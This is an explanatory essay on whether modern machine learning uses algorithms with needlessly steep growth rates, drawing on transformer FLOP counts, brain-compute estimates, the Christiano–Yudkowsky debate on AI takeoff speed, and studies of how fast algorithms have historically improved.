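# Does modern machine learning use algorithms in the wrong complexity class, and how much faster could a better one be?

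## The question and the terms it needs

The amount of work an algorithm does depends on the size of its input. When a list doubles in length, a procedure that looks at each item once does twice the work, while one that compares each item with every other item does about four times the work. The difference is negligible on a short list, but on a long enough one it determines whether the computation is feasible. Machine learning repeats a handful of such procedures on an enormous scale, so it matters whether any of them does more work than the problem requires.

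In 2018 a commenter claimed that many modern machine learning algorithms are in the wrong complexity class. The comment appeared in an online thread under "Arguments about fast takeoff", a post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). "Takeoff" is the period when AI goes from roughly matching people to far surpassing them. It might look like a breakthrough inside one small group or a continuous acceleration spread across many. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that the gradual version was more likely. Some of his opponents suspected that AI lacked a "secret sauce", a single ingredient that would make it far more capable as soon as somebody found it.

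In technical terms, the commenter suspected that researchers are solving certain problems "in the wrong complexity class", meaning with algorithms whose computation grows faster with problem size than it has to. Finding an algorithm with slower growth would abruptly reduce the computation needed for that step. If this happens shortly before AI can speed up its own development, the commenter reasoned, that process could amplify the reduction into a fast takeoff, especially if existing computers are already powerful enough to exploit the new method. One such case would be enough for the argument, if it were the last crucial sub-problem on the way to self-improving AI. The commenter thought that many parts of modern machine learning use such inefficient algorithms, but did not promise that a better one would be found or that a jump would follow.

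The commenter also proposed a test for historical precedents. A strong precedent would be an advance that improved the average growth rate on the inputs people really had and also ran something like 100 times faster on problem instances that were already typical before the discovery. The commenter gave 100 as an example, without deriving it. The requirement about typical instances matters more, because without it a method that helps only on gigantic inputs would qualify. The commenter therefore ruled out Strassen's method for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which has a better growth rate than the schoolbook method but offered no such gain at ordinary sizes. A weaker precedent would be an advance that by itself turned a tiny specialism into a viable field.

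Christiano asked for examples. He knew of none with significant economic impact, and wrote that his view would change a lot if such advances were common and a bit if there had ever been one. The commenter could offer only an unpublished case from their own research, which was probably too niche to be commercial, and some historical candidates, most of which they labelled "very-maybe". They expected few cases because no giant gain remains once an algorithm's growth rate is close to the best possible. By their estimate, which they admitted used made-up numbers, a problem that many people care about should see such a jump never, once or twice in human history. Jumps seemed more common among obscure problems that few people had tried to solve. This is very thin evidence for a claim about all of machine learning, although asking for examples is a usable test.

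The commenter expected many vision algorithms to gain a better growth rate by working on images compressed with a wavelet transform. The transform rewrites a picture as a list of coefficients, a few of them large and most close to zero. An algorithm could then read only the coefficients it needed, and the computation it needed would stop rising with the picture's resolution. The commenter also expected the gain to disappoint, because GPUs, the chips that run most machine learning, are extremely fast at dense matrix multiplication (multiplying full tables without skipping any entry), and the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, already takes very little computation.

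### Growth rates, constant factors and crossover size

Suppose two programs do the same job on n items. The old one takes n² steps, and the new one takes 50 × n × log₂ n steps, where log₂ n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. Their growth rates are n² and n log n. The 50 is a constant factor, a multiplier that stays the same at every problem size.

| Items (n) | Old program, steps | New program, steps | Speed-up from switching |
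| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10,000 | 33,000 | 0.3 (a slowdown) |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 500,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 6.6 million | 15 |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 83 million | 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |

The two programs take the same time at about 440 items. This is the crossover size, above which the algorithm whose running time grows more slowly is faster. The speed-up reaches 100 only at about 82,000 items, so whether the new program passes the commenter's test depends on the typical size of the jobs people ran on the old one. It fails if those jobs had 1,000 items, where it is only twice as fast, but passes if they had 100,000.

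If an engineer keeps the old method but makes it run 100 times faster through better code, the change meets the speed condition at every size but fails the growth-rate condition. The faster code also beats the new algorithm on every job below 82,000 items. One has to measure the speed-up at several sizes to tell the two kinds of progress apart. A constant speed-up suggests a better constant factor, while one that keeps rising with size suggests a better growth rate.

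The example also explains the commenter's remark about existing hardware. A machine limited to 10 billion steps can handle 100,000 items with the old program and about 8.7 million with the new one. This improvement is available as soon as the new program is discovered and requires no new chips.

### The textbook meaning of "complexity class"

Complexity theorists use the term for sets of problems, whereas the commenter was sorting algorithms. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes their field as the study of the resources, often computation time, needed to solve problems or verify solutions. According to Arbital's *Complexity theory*, a class is a set of decision problems (questions with a yes or no answer) that a machine can solve under particular constraints. The best-known class is P, the problems solvable in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input size. Both n² and n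 log n fall within that limit, so a programmer who replaces an n² algorithm with an n log n one leaves the problem in P.

Theorists also discard constant factors on purpose. Their standard model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time. Arbital points out that a machine that could skip two cells per step might finish in half the time, but that the growth rate is surprisingly robust to such changes. This gives theorists a good reason to ignore the factor of two, though it still matters to someone paying for a data centre.

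Textbook results also usually describe the hardest input of each size, whereas the commenter's test was about the empirical average. The two can differ greatly. The sorting method quicksort takes about n² steps on the worst lists but about n log n on average, and programmers use it despite its worst case. Photographs and sentences are very different from worst-case inputs, so a proof about the hardest case may have little relevance to them.

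Textbook theory helps judge whether an algorithm is in the "wrong" complexity class. An algorithm gives an upper bound on the number of steps a problem requires. Showing that no algorithm can do better requires proving a lower bound, which applies to every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Sorting by comparing items has a lower bound of n log n, which is why the commenter could write that even a superintelligence would not beat it. Nobody has a comparable bound for a task like learning to predict text, partly because nobody has defined the task precisely enough to prove one. When the best known algorithm takes more steps than the best known lower bound, a better algorithm may exist, or the true lower bound may be higher than anyone has proved.

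### The arithmetic of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is the tokens the model is given, and n is how many there are. The model represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. A stack of layers, often dozens, updates these lists using weights, which are numbers learned during training. The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

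The appendix to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) contains a count of the work in one standard layer. It rests on a single rule: multiplying a table of m rows and k columns by a table of k rows and p columns takes 2mkp FLOP, because every step is one multiplication and one addition. For a single text of n tokens the layer does the following:

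- It multiplies the tokens' lists by three d × d weight matrices to produce three new lists per token, the queries, keys and values, for 6nd² FLOP.
- It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for every pair of tokens, for 2n²d FLOP.
- It uses the scores to form weighted sums of the values, so that information moves between tokens, for another 2n²d.
- It multiplies the result by one more d × d weight matrix, for 2nd².
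- It passes each token separately through a feed-forward network, two weight matrices that widen the list to 4d numbers and shrink it back, for 16nd².

The total is 24nd² FLOP in the weight matrices and 4n²d in attention, the step that compares tokens with each other.

A layer of this kind has about 12d² weights, a figure that also appears in *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024). Dividing 24nd² FLOP by n tokens and 12d² weights gives 2 FLOP per weight per token, the usual rule of thumb for a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output). These are the one multiplication and one addition that use each weight for each token. The rule excludes attention's 4n²d FLOP because the pairwise comparisons multiply tokens' numbers with each other, without using any weights.

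Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. This takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the layer's inputs, as *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) explains. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token. The figure rises to 8 when developers save memory by rerunning the forward pass instead of storing its results, the practice assumed in *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021). At 6 FLOP, training a model with 145 billion weights on 300 billion tokens would take 6 × 145 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

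Attention takes n/(6d) times as much computation as the weight matrices, so it dominates only when the context length n is more than six times the width d. One model in the Megatron-LM experiments had 145 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 12,288. For that width, the formulas give the following amounts of computation per token in each layer (arithmetic).

| Context (tokens) | Weight matrices, billion FLOP | Attention, billion FLOP | Attention's share | Speed-up if attention were free |
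| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 8,192 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 73,728 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% | 2 |
| 128,000 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 49 | 93% | 15 |

In 2021 *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* treated attention's matrix products as small enough to neglect. That was reasonable for contexts of a few thousand tokens but would be badly wrong for a million. The last column gives the largest speedup that improving attention alone could achieve in this model, however good the new growth rate. A speedup of 100, the commenter's figure, would require attention to take no compute at a context of about 7.3 million tokens (arithmetic).

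Real models differ from these formulas mostly in the constants. A language model normally compares each token only with earlier ones, so software that skips the unused half of the comparisons reduces 4n²d to about 2n²d. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so the 2 FLOP apply only to those weights. The formulas also omit the final step, which turns the last layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that step would add about 0.4% to the weight-matrix FLOP of the 145-billion-weight model (arithmetic).

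Running time also depends on how many operations must happen one after another, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) distinguish an algorithm's work, the total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain of operations that must run in sequence. Depth limits how short the running time can be, however many chips are available. A language model writes one token at a time, so its depth grows with every token. Besta and colleagues identify this sequential writing as the bottleneck in training reasoning models by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good attempts. The 6-FLOP rule also underestimates the compute this training needs. The model uses 2 FLOP per weight per token to write its attempts and another 6 to learn from them,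 for a total of at least 8, not counting any separate models that score the attempts.

### What "size" can mean

An algorithm's growth rate depends on which quantity measures the size of the problem, and machine learning has at least five candidates. As context length n increases, the computation for attention grows as n², while the computation for the weight matrices grows only as n. As width d increases, attention computation grows as d and weight-matrix computation as d².

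However, the number of weights is also proportional to d², so the compute for these matrix multiplications grows linearly with the number of weights, at 2 FLOP per weight per token. Someone who says that the weight matrices are in the wrong complexity class could therefore mean that a d × d multiplication should take fewer than d² steps per token, or that a model should not have to use all its weights on every token. A researcher could achieve either one without the other.

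For a fixed number of weights, training compute grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. Doubling both the number of weights and the number of tokens quadruples the compute.

Target error, the amount of computing needed to bring a model's mistakes down to a given level, is the hardest of the five to handle and probably the one that matters most to anyone who wants a better model. A fitted formula for the relation between computing and error is called a scaling law. In an invented example, every tenfold increase in computing removes a tenth of the remaining error. Halving the error would then take about 6.6 tenfold increases, or roughly four million times the computing. Under this law, a constant-factor gain of 100 is equivalent to two tenfold increases and reduces error by about 19%. An algorithm that made error fall faster as computing grew would help far more.

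*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) made something close to the commenter's claim, with performance as the size. It covered 1,058 research papers in image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named entity recognition (picking out names in text), and found that computing requirements had risen rapidly in all of these areas and had been central to the improvements. The requirements were rising faster than the known theoretical lower bounds, which suggested that much less computing might be enough. The survey is old for this field, and a gap above a known lower bound is weak evidence, since a stronger proof could close it as well as a better algorithm. The paper also concluded that deep learning requires heavy computation by design. If so, some of the steep growth in computing may come from the decision to learn with very large, flexible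 models, and would remain even if every matrix multiplication inside them were optimal.

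## The view that a far better learning algorithm exists

The 2018 commenter meant particular steps, such as a vision algorithm that reads more of an image than it needs. Other writers make the larger claim that the method by which a network learns from data is itself inefficient. Their main evidence is the human brain, which learns to speak, plan and reason from one person's experience. If it does so with far less data or computation than a neural network, then the brain already uses a better learning algorithm, though nobody has written it down.

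*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* (2021) states this view most boldly. An algorithmic overhang means that existing computing hardware would become far more useful as soon as a better algorithm was found. The post predicts that neural networks use data too inefficiently to beat people in every domain (excluding robotics), however far they are scaled up. It says the brain's core algorithm "scales much better as a function of its training data size" and could be described in a handful of scientific papers. It predicts that the algorithm would run at scale on silicon within ten years of those papers becoming public, and that within another ten a start-up could afford to run it beyond the level of the smartest person alive.

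The claim about scaling concerns growth rates as the amount of data increases. The post contains no curve or measurement to support it, and its author deliberately left out some technical ideas. When a reader asked how likely the claims were, the author answered "at least 10%". Another reader gave a 60% chance that a different, better-scaling algorithm exists and far less than a 5% chance that the first ten-year deadline would be met.

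Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, helped prompt that post with his 2021 essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. The essay assumes that human intelligence has a "secret sauce" in the form of a learning algorithm, that this algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand it although nobody does yet, and that somebody eventually will. Byrnes didn't fully believe these assumptions and offered no evidence for them. He concluded that, if they were true, industrial-scale systems might arrive less than ten years after the discovery, and training one might cost less than $10 million. He called this plausible, by which he meant a probability above roughly 25%.

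By 2025 Byrnes was defending a similar idea as his actual forecast. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence), not from larger language models. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance focus on language models. He complains that many of them agree the algorithms might change, but then answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

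### How much computing a brain does

The $10 million figure comes from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. She multiplied an estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, by 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years. The result, 10²⁴ FLOP, is the "lifetime anchor" in Byrnes's title, and that much computing cost about $10 million in 2019.

The speed estimate comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The first estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model neurons and their connections well enough to reproduce the brain's abilities. The second takes the computing power engineers need to imitate one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The third uses the brain's energy budget to set a physical upper limit on its computation.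 The fourth, which he treats only briefly, is based on how much information moves within the brain. He relied most on the first, which gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used to train models, still listed xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares it with a human lifetime of 10⁹ seconds (arithmetic).

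| Assumed brain speed, FLOP per second | Lifetime total, FLOP | Grok 4's training as a multiple of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 10²² | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (his best guess) | 10²⁴ | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end) | 10²⁶ | 5 |
| 10²¹ (under 10% likely to be too little) | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 |

Within Carlsmith's main range, the network used between 5 and 50,000 times as much computing as the brain. That would also meet one of the 2018 commenter's conditions, that existing computers are already powerful enough to exploit the new method. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so an undisclosed training run could already be several times larger than Grok 4's, which would widen the gap.

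The last row shows that the neuroscience could still reverse the result. A reader of the overhang post pointed to a 2021 paper in which imitating one type of neuron took a network of five to eight layers, each about 128 units wide. Seven such layers have about 115,000 weights. Running them 1,000 times a second for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and a lifetime at that rate would use more than forty times the compute of Grok 4's training (arithmetic). This estimate is very crude, and Carlsmith gave little weight to the high estimates he got from similar models of neurons in the retina.

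Carlsmith's figures also estimate how much computing would be enough with the right software, which may be more than the minimum. Byrnes stresses this point. Cotra had multiplied the lifetime total by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because human artefacts tend to be much less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes replies that Carlsmith had already translated neurons into computer arithmetic, so the factor counts the same inefficiency twice. He would use a factor well below 1. A laptop needs far less computation to multiply two numbers directly than to simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. Similarly, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a simulation of 30 neurons that produce a steady rhythm.

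Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because companies could already have afforded a run of roughly this size and none had produced a transformative model. Byrnes answers that companies couldn't have run an algorithm nobody knows. This is a fair reply, but it means that failures of present methods can't count against his view. Evidence against it could still come from ordinary networks succeeding at things he thinks require a different algorithm.

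Another weakness of the comparison with Grok 4 is that the model and the person used their computing to learn different things. Grok 4 has absorbed text on more subjects than anyone could study, while a person has spent 30 years learning to see, walk and deal with other people. Grok 4 also may not be a good example of what a network can do with its computing. The news site Transformer reports, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. If they are right, part of the factor of 500 is due to one company's methods and is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

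### Words heard and words read

The overhang post was mainly about data, where the gap looks larger and depends less on unsettled neuroscience. Suppose, for illustration, that a child hears 20,000 words a day, or about 150 million by the age of 20. A training set of 30 trillion words, the size AI researcher Andrew Trask uses in an example discussed below, is about 200,000 times larger. Doubling the child's daily intake would still leave a factor of about 100,000. Training data is measured in tokens, which are often shorter than words, but this makes little difference to a gap this large.

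Board games show a smaller gap in the same direction. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about 5 million games against itself, according to Carlsmith. Somebody who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, or about 45 times fewer. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player, so this comparison isn't at equal skill either.

A child also learns from much more than words. A person's senses take in roughly 10¹⁶ bits over three decades. The model's 30 trillion words of text, at six characters a word, come to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, so by this measure the person has received several times more data (arithmetic). But most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk, so sight probably can't explain the whole difference in language learning. Researchers have begun to test this more directly by training networks on about as many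 words as a child encounters.

### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neuroscience and GPU programming, also compares machine learning with the brain but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimates that 30 years of brain activity amount to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. He argues that networks trained with that much computing already capture much, but not all, of human intelligence. On this view, ability rises with training compute in both brains and networks. Animals also fit this pattern, since a bee's brain does far less computing in its lifetime than a raven's, and a raven's does far less than a person's. If brains and networks reach similar ability with similar amounts of computing, there is no large gap that an undiscovered algorithm would be needed to explain.

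Cannell also considers memory operations, which FLOP counts leave out. A chip must fetch a number from memory before using it, and a high-end GPU can do roughly 1,000 times more arithmetic operations than fetches per second. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he puts GPT-4's training at perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP but only 10²² memory operations. He puts the brain's lifetime total at 10²³ to 10²⁵ memory operations, so by his figures the brain uses 10 to 1,000 times more of them than GPT-4's training did. Allowing for both resources, he estimates that a network on GPUs would need 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP to match a human lifetime of learning.

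He also doubts that a hugely better method remains undiscovered. Evolution selected among brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and produced similar ones in separate lineages. Researchers then reached the same general solution, neural networks that approximate statistical inference. A method many orders of magnitude better would have to be radically different, hard to find, fully general, and still fast on hardware that companies increasingly build for neural networks.

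This argument is weaker if evolution could search only among designs that living cells can implement. Byrnes points out that silicon chips are perhaps ten million times faster than neurons, so they can run methods that no brain could use. Cannell answers that a chip gets most of its power from doing many things at once, so a long chain of single steps would leave nearly all of its 100 billion transistors idle.

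Even if Cannell is right about computation, the gap in data remains. He says that AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo Zero, learned no more from each game than the brain does, and won by training on vastly more games. A network and a brain could therefore do similar amounts of computing while the brain learned much more from each example. That would matter a great deal where data is scarce or expensive.

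People also disagree about how different the brain's method would have to be. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) arranges the discoveries behind language models as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s to written-out reasoning in 2024, and discusses where AGI would branch off. The brain is a neural network, so the branch probably starts after that first discovery. Byrnes assumed a more radical difference, well beyond a new arrangement of layers. He had in mind something like a method that infers small probabilistic programs.

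### What evolution contributed

Natural selection shaped the wiring and learning rules of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime anchor does not count that optimization. A language model usually starts from random weights, so some of the child's apparent efficiency may come from a better starting point.

The human genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections, so evolution must have passed on something more like a plan for building and training a brain. Byrnes therefore compares the genome to a program's source code and a person's life to a training run.

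A short program can still take a great deal of computation to find, so the genome's small size doesn't show that evolution needed little computation to produce it. But Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP also leaves out the decades of research that produced its source code. Anyone who adds evolution to the brain's total should add that research to the model's. It seems more reasonable to leave both out when asking how much computation a learning algorithm takes to run, and to include both when asking how hard a better one would be to discover.

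### Why one comparison can't reveal a growth rate

Suppose Carlsmith's best guess is right and Grok 4 is as capable as an adult, an assumption that favours the network as much as possible. The network then needed 500 times as much computing as the brain at that one level of ability. In the first of two invented cases, it needs 500 times as much at every level. In the second, the computing it needs grows as the 1.5th power of what the brain needs.

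| Brain's computing at a given level of ability, FLOP | Network's multiple if the gap is a constant factor | Network's multiple if its cost grows faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 500 | 50 |
| 10²⁴ | 500 | 500 |
| 10²⁶ | 500 | 5,000 |

Both cases fit the human comparison perfectly, because they agree in the middle row, but the present learning method would be in the wrong complexity class only in the second. The data gap is ambiguous in the same way. A person might learn from 200,000 times fewer words because evolution gave them a head start, because they learn a fixed amount more from each word, or because their error falls faster as the number of words grows.

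Separating the two cases requires the ratio at another level of ability. Cannell in effect tries to supply one by comparing species, and he reads the result as favouring the constant factor. An error in the estimated computation per neuron would shift every animal's total by about the same factor, so it need not invalidate this comparison. The harder problem is that nobody has a common scale of ability for bees, ravens and language models. Without one, the comparison could rank the animals correctly and still get the growth rate wrong. A cleaner test would follow children and networks as they learn the same skill from increasing amounts of the same material, and compare how quickly their errors fall.

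### Trask's library

In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Andrew Trask reaches a much larger number without measuring brains. He estimates that models of roughly the GPT-3 generation used about a million times as much computing as they needed. He reasons that if a new version gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, 90% of the old version's computing was unnecessary. Companies tolerated this waste because they were racing each other, and spending $100 million to finish a model in three months can make more sense than spending $10 million and taking eight.

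Trask announces four sources of waste but numbers only three. The largest is that a model like GPT-3 uses all its weights for every token. He compares it to a librarian who, asked for the rules of chess, reads every page in the library before answering with a single word, then starts again for the next word. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, popularised models that divide the network into sections and use only some of them for each token. Trask credits this with a saving of 25 to 50 times. He then imagines dividing the network more finely, as if the librarian could select single books and then single pages, and estimates a further saving of 4,000 to 39 million times.

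The second source is the work of discovering how knowledge is organised. Each new model does this from scratch, and it requires a larger network than the finished knowledge would need. Trask takes a factor of 10 to 40 from research on shrinking trained models. The third source is retraining the whole model in order to update it. He thinks training could almost disappear if developers kept a small "cognitive core" of logic and grammar and looked up facts elsewhere. He puts training at five-sevenths of a leading company's computing, so removing it would save a factor of 3.5. The missing fourth source is probably the rereading of an uploaded document for every word of the answer, which appears in his library story but not in his sums. He notes that GPT-3 already avoided some repeated work by storing intermediate results.

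Multiplying the low figures gives 4,000 × 10 × 3.5, or 140,000. The high figures give 5.46 billion. Trask calls a 10⁵- to 10⁷-fold reduction very plausible, but admits that the estimate rests on intuition and that the answer depends on how separable the world's knowledge is.

Nearly all of the total comes from the library analogy, whose numbers are inconsistent. Trask allows roughly 1,900 to 2.6 million books per section and 100 to 300 pages per book, which multiply to between 190,000 and 780 million, but he gives 4,000 to 39 million without explaining the difference. A more serious problem is that some abilities are useful for every question. Trask accepts that grammar and reasoning belong to a core that the model always uses. If this core held just 1% of the weights, using fewer of the others could save at most a factor of 100.

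Trask does, however, identify something that could change a growth rate. With a good catalogue, finding one page takes hardly any longer when the library doubles. A network that looked up knowledge this way could gain more of it without a matching rise in the computing for each token. The factors of 10 to 40 and 3.5, by contrast, are constants in his calculation. He thinks one or more software updates could remove the remaining waste at any time. The nearest precedent he gives is DeepSeek's 25- to 50-fold saving, and even his lowest total is 2,800 times the top of that range (arithmetic).

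## The view that progress comes gradually, and the record of other algorithms

Trask thinks a few software updates could remove most of the waste at any time. Christiano's 2018 argument gives a reason to doubt that any single update could do so much. He argues that a somewhat worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. If both are true, the worse version comes first, and the powerful AI arrives in a world that its predecessors are already transforming.

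Christiano turned this into a forecast about the economy. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

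Christiano argues that designers have to trade some qualities against others, such as generality against speed, and that at any given time there is a limit to how good a combination anyone can build. When many well-funded people are trying to improve on that limit, they have usually made the easy improvements already, so progress comes in small steps. An algorithm that suddenly made a leading system 100 times cheaper to run would have to be one that all of these people had missed. Christiano accepts that individual projects often leap forward when they learn a trick that others already know, but he expects this to be rare among the leading projects.

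### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since at least 2008 that AI could become superintelligent very quickly, answered the essay section by section in September 2021. He accepted that every breakthrough has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. For example, no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes 0.999 others to split on average, and grows if it causes 1.001. An engineer would hardly notice the difference between the two designs, but only the second produces much power.

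His main example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have nearly all of its machinery but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. He concluded that a small change to a mind's design can greatly change what it can do. An algorithm with a better growth rate could have a similarly large effect, since changing a few lines of code can make an infeasible computation easy.

Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so a simple change that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and sells millions once it does. AI companies want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects them to find such changes early. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make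 them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that simple changes to chimpanzees probably existed, and asks whether people are likely to miss similar changes to AI.

They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Yudkowsky saw it as a sharp break from earlier progress. Christiano thought such breaks happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. His view allows for sudden jumps in neglected areas, but he expected AI to be far from neglected by the time it became transformative, with annual research spending perhaps in the trillions of dollars.

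Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month or an hour, too short for the earlier system to have much effect. He also doubted that economic output would reveal the earlier stages, because regulation can keep a useful invention off the market for years. They tried, with little success, to find a bet that would separate their views in advance. But the history of algorithms offers some evidence on one part of the dispute, which is how long people can search for a large improvement without finding it.

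### The record of 113 algorithm families

The most systematic evidence comes from Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They compared computer science courses at 20 leading universities and chose 11 subfields that the courses had in common, from cryptography to bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, 57 in all. From the problems that the textbooks' authors considered important, they kept only those that at least one research paper had addressed directly, to exclude classroom exercises. This gave them 113 "families", each containing the algorithms that solve one problem. The family for sorting a list by comparing its items, for example, has 18 algorithms.

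They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its running time grew more slowly on the worst possible inputs. Better code, lower memory use and spreading the same work over more processors did not count. By this standard, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. The 2018 commenter's made-up estimate of zero, one or two jumps per problem was close to this, although many of the counted improvements would fail the commenter's 100-fold test. For example, a change from n^2.9 to n^2.8 counts but makes a job of a million items only about four times faster (arithmetic).

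Just under half of the families barely improved, even on large problems, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. In that 14%, the first algorithm typically took exponential time, meaning that each additional item multiplies the number of steps, and a later one took only polynomial time, such as n³. One example is arranging entries in a search tree so that the most common ones are quickest to reach. The obvious method takes exponential time. A method that solves small parts of the tree first and reuses the results takes n³ steps, and in 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n². In the same year, Hu and Tucker published an n log n method for a special case, in which all the entries sit at the ends of the tree's branches.

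Sherry and Thompson compared improvements in 110 of the algorithm families with improvements in computer chips, as measured by a standard benchmark of processor speed. The results depend heavily on the size of the problem.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median family's improvement per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

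For the median algorithm family, gains from better algorithms overtake gains from hardware only at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion. Algorithms for nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one, have improved 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million.

The yearly averages make progress look steadier than it was. Replacing an n² algorithm with an n log n one makes a job of 1,000 items about 100 times faster. If this happened once in the 79 years from 1940 to 2019, the average improvement would work out to 6% a year, the same as for the median family. Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as large but infrequent, and hardware progress as smooth.

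Sudden jumps are therefore normal for a single problem. This gives Yudkowsky some support, but Christiano's claim was about the usefulness of whole AI systems, which depend on many algorithms. If a program has 20 steps that take equal time and a discovery reduces the time for one of them to almost nothing, the program's running time falls by only about 5%. A series of such discoveries at different times could look like smooth progress. The whole system would jump only if the improved step had taken up nearly all of the running time, or had been the only thing preventing the system from working at all.

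Sherry and Thompson also checked whether algorithms with better growth rates tend to have worse constant factors, which would make the gains look larger than they were. In 65% of the families, they could count the steps of the first and last algorithms with constants included, and the improvements were nearly the same. The best-known exception is fast matrix multiplication, where some methods have constants so large that nobody seems to have implemented them. Matrix multiplication is also the operation that neural networks use most. Their check counted steps rather than the time a chip takes, which also depends on the kind of steps.

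### How large a problem has to be

The commenter required a 100-fold speed-up on problems that were already typical, while Sherry and Thompson used the same three problem sizes for every algorithm family. A billion items may be far more than anyone would have tried with the older algorithm. The following table gives the problem size at which several kinds of improvement reach a 100-fold speed-up, calculated assuming equal constant factors.

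| Change in growth rate | Size at which the speed-up reaches 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 2ⁿ to n³ | 20 |
| n³ to n² | 100 |
| n² to n log₂ n | 1,000 |
| Schoolbook matrix multiplication to Strassen's method | 24 billion rows |
| n log₂ n to n | 10³⁰ |

Replacing an exponential algorithm with an n³ one can easily pass the test, because someone could run the old algorithm on 20 items in only about a million steps. Such replacements produced the most dramatic results in the study. The compute-intensive steps of a transformer already scale only as the square of the context length or the width, so the 14% of families with transformative improvements are a poor guide to how much those steps could improve. Going from n² to n log n is a better comparison, and it can still be a very large gain for a context of 100,000 tokens.

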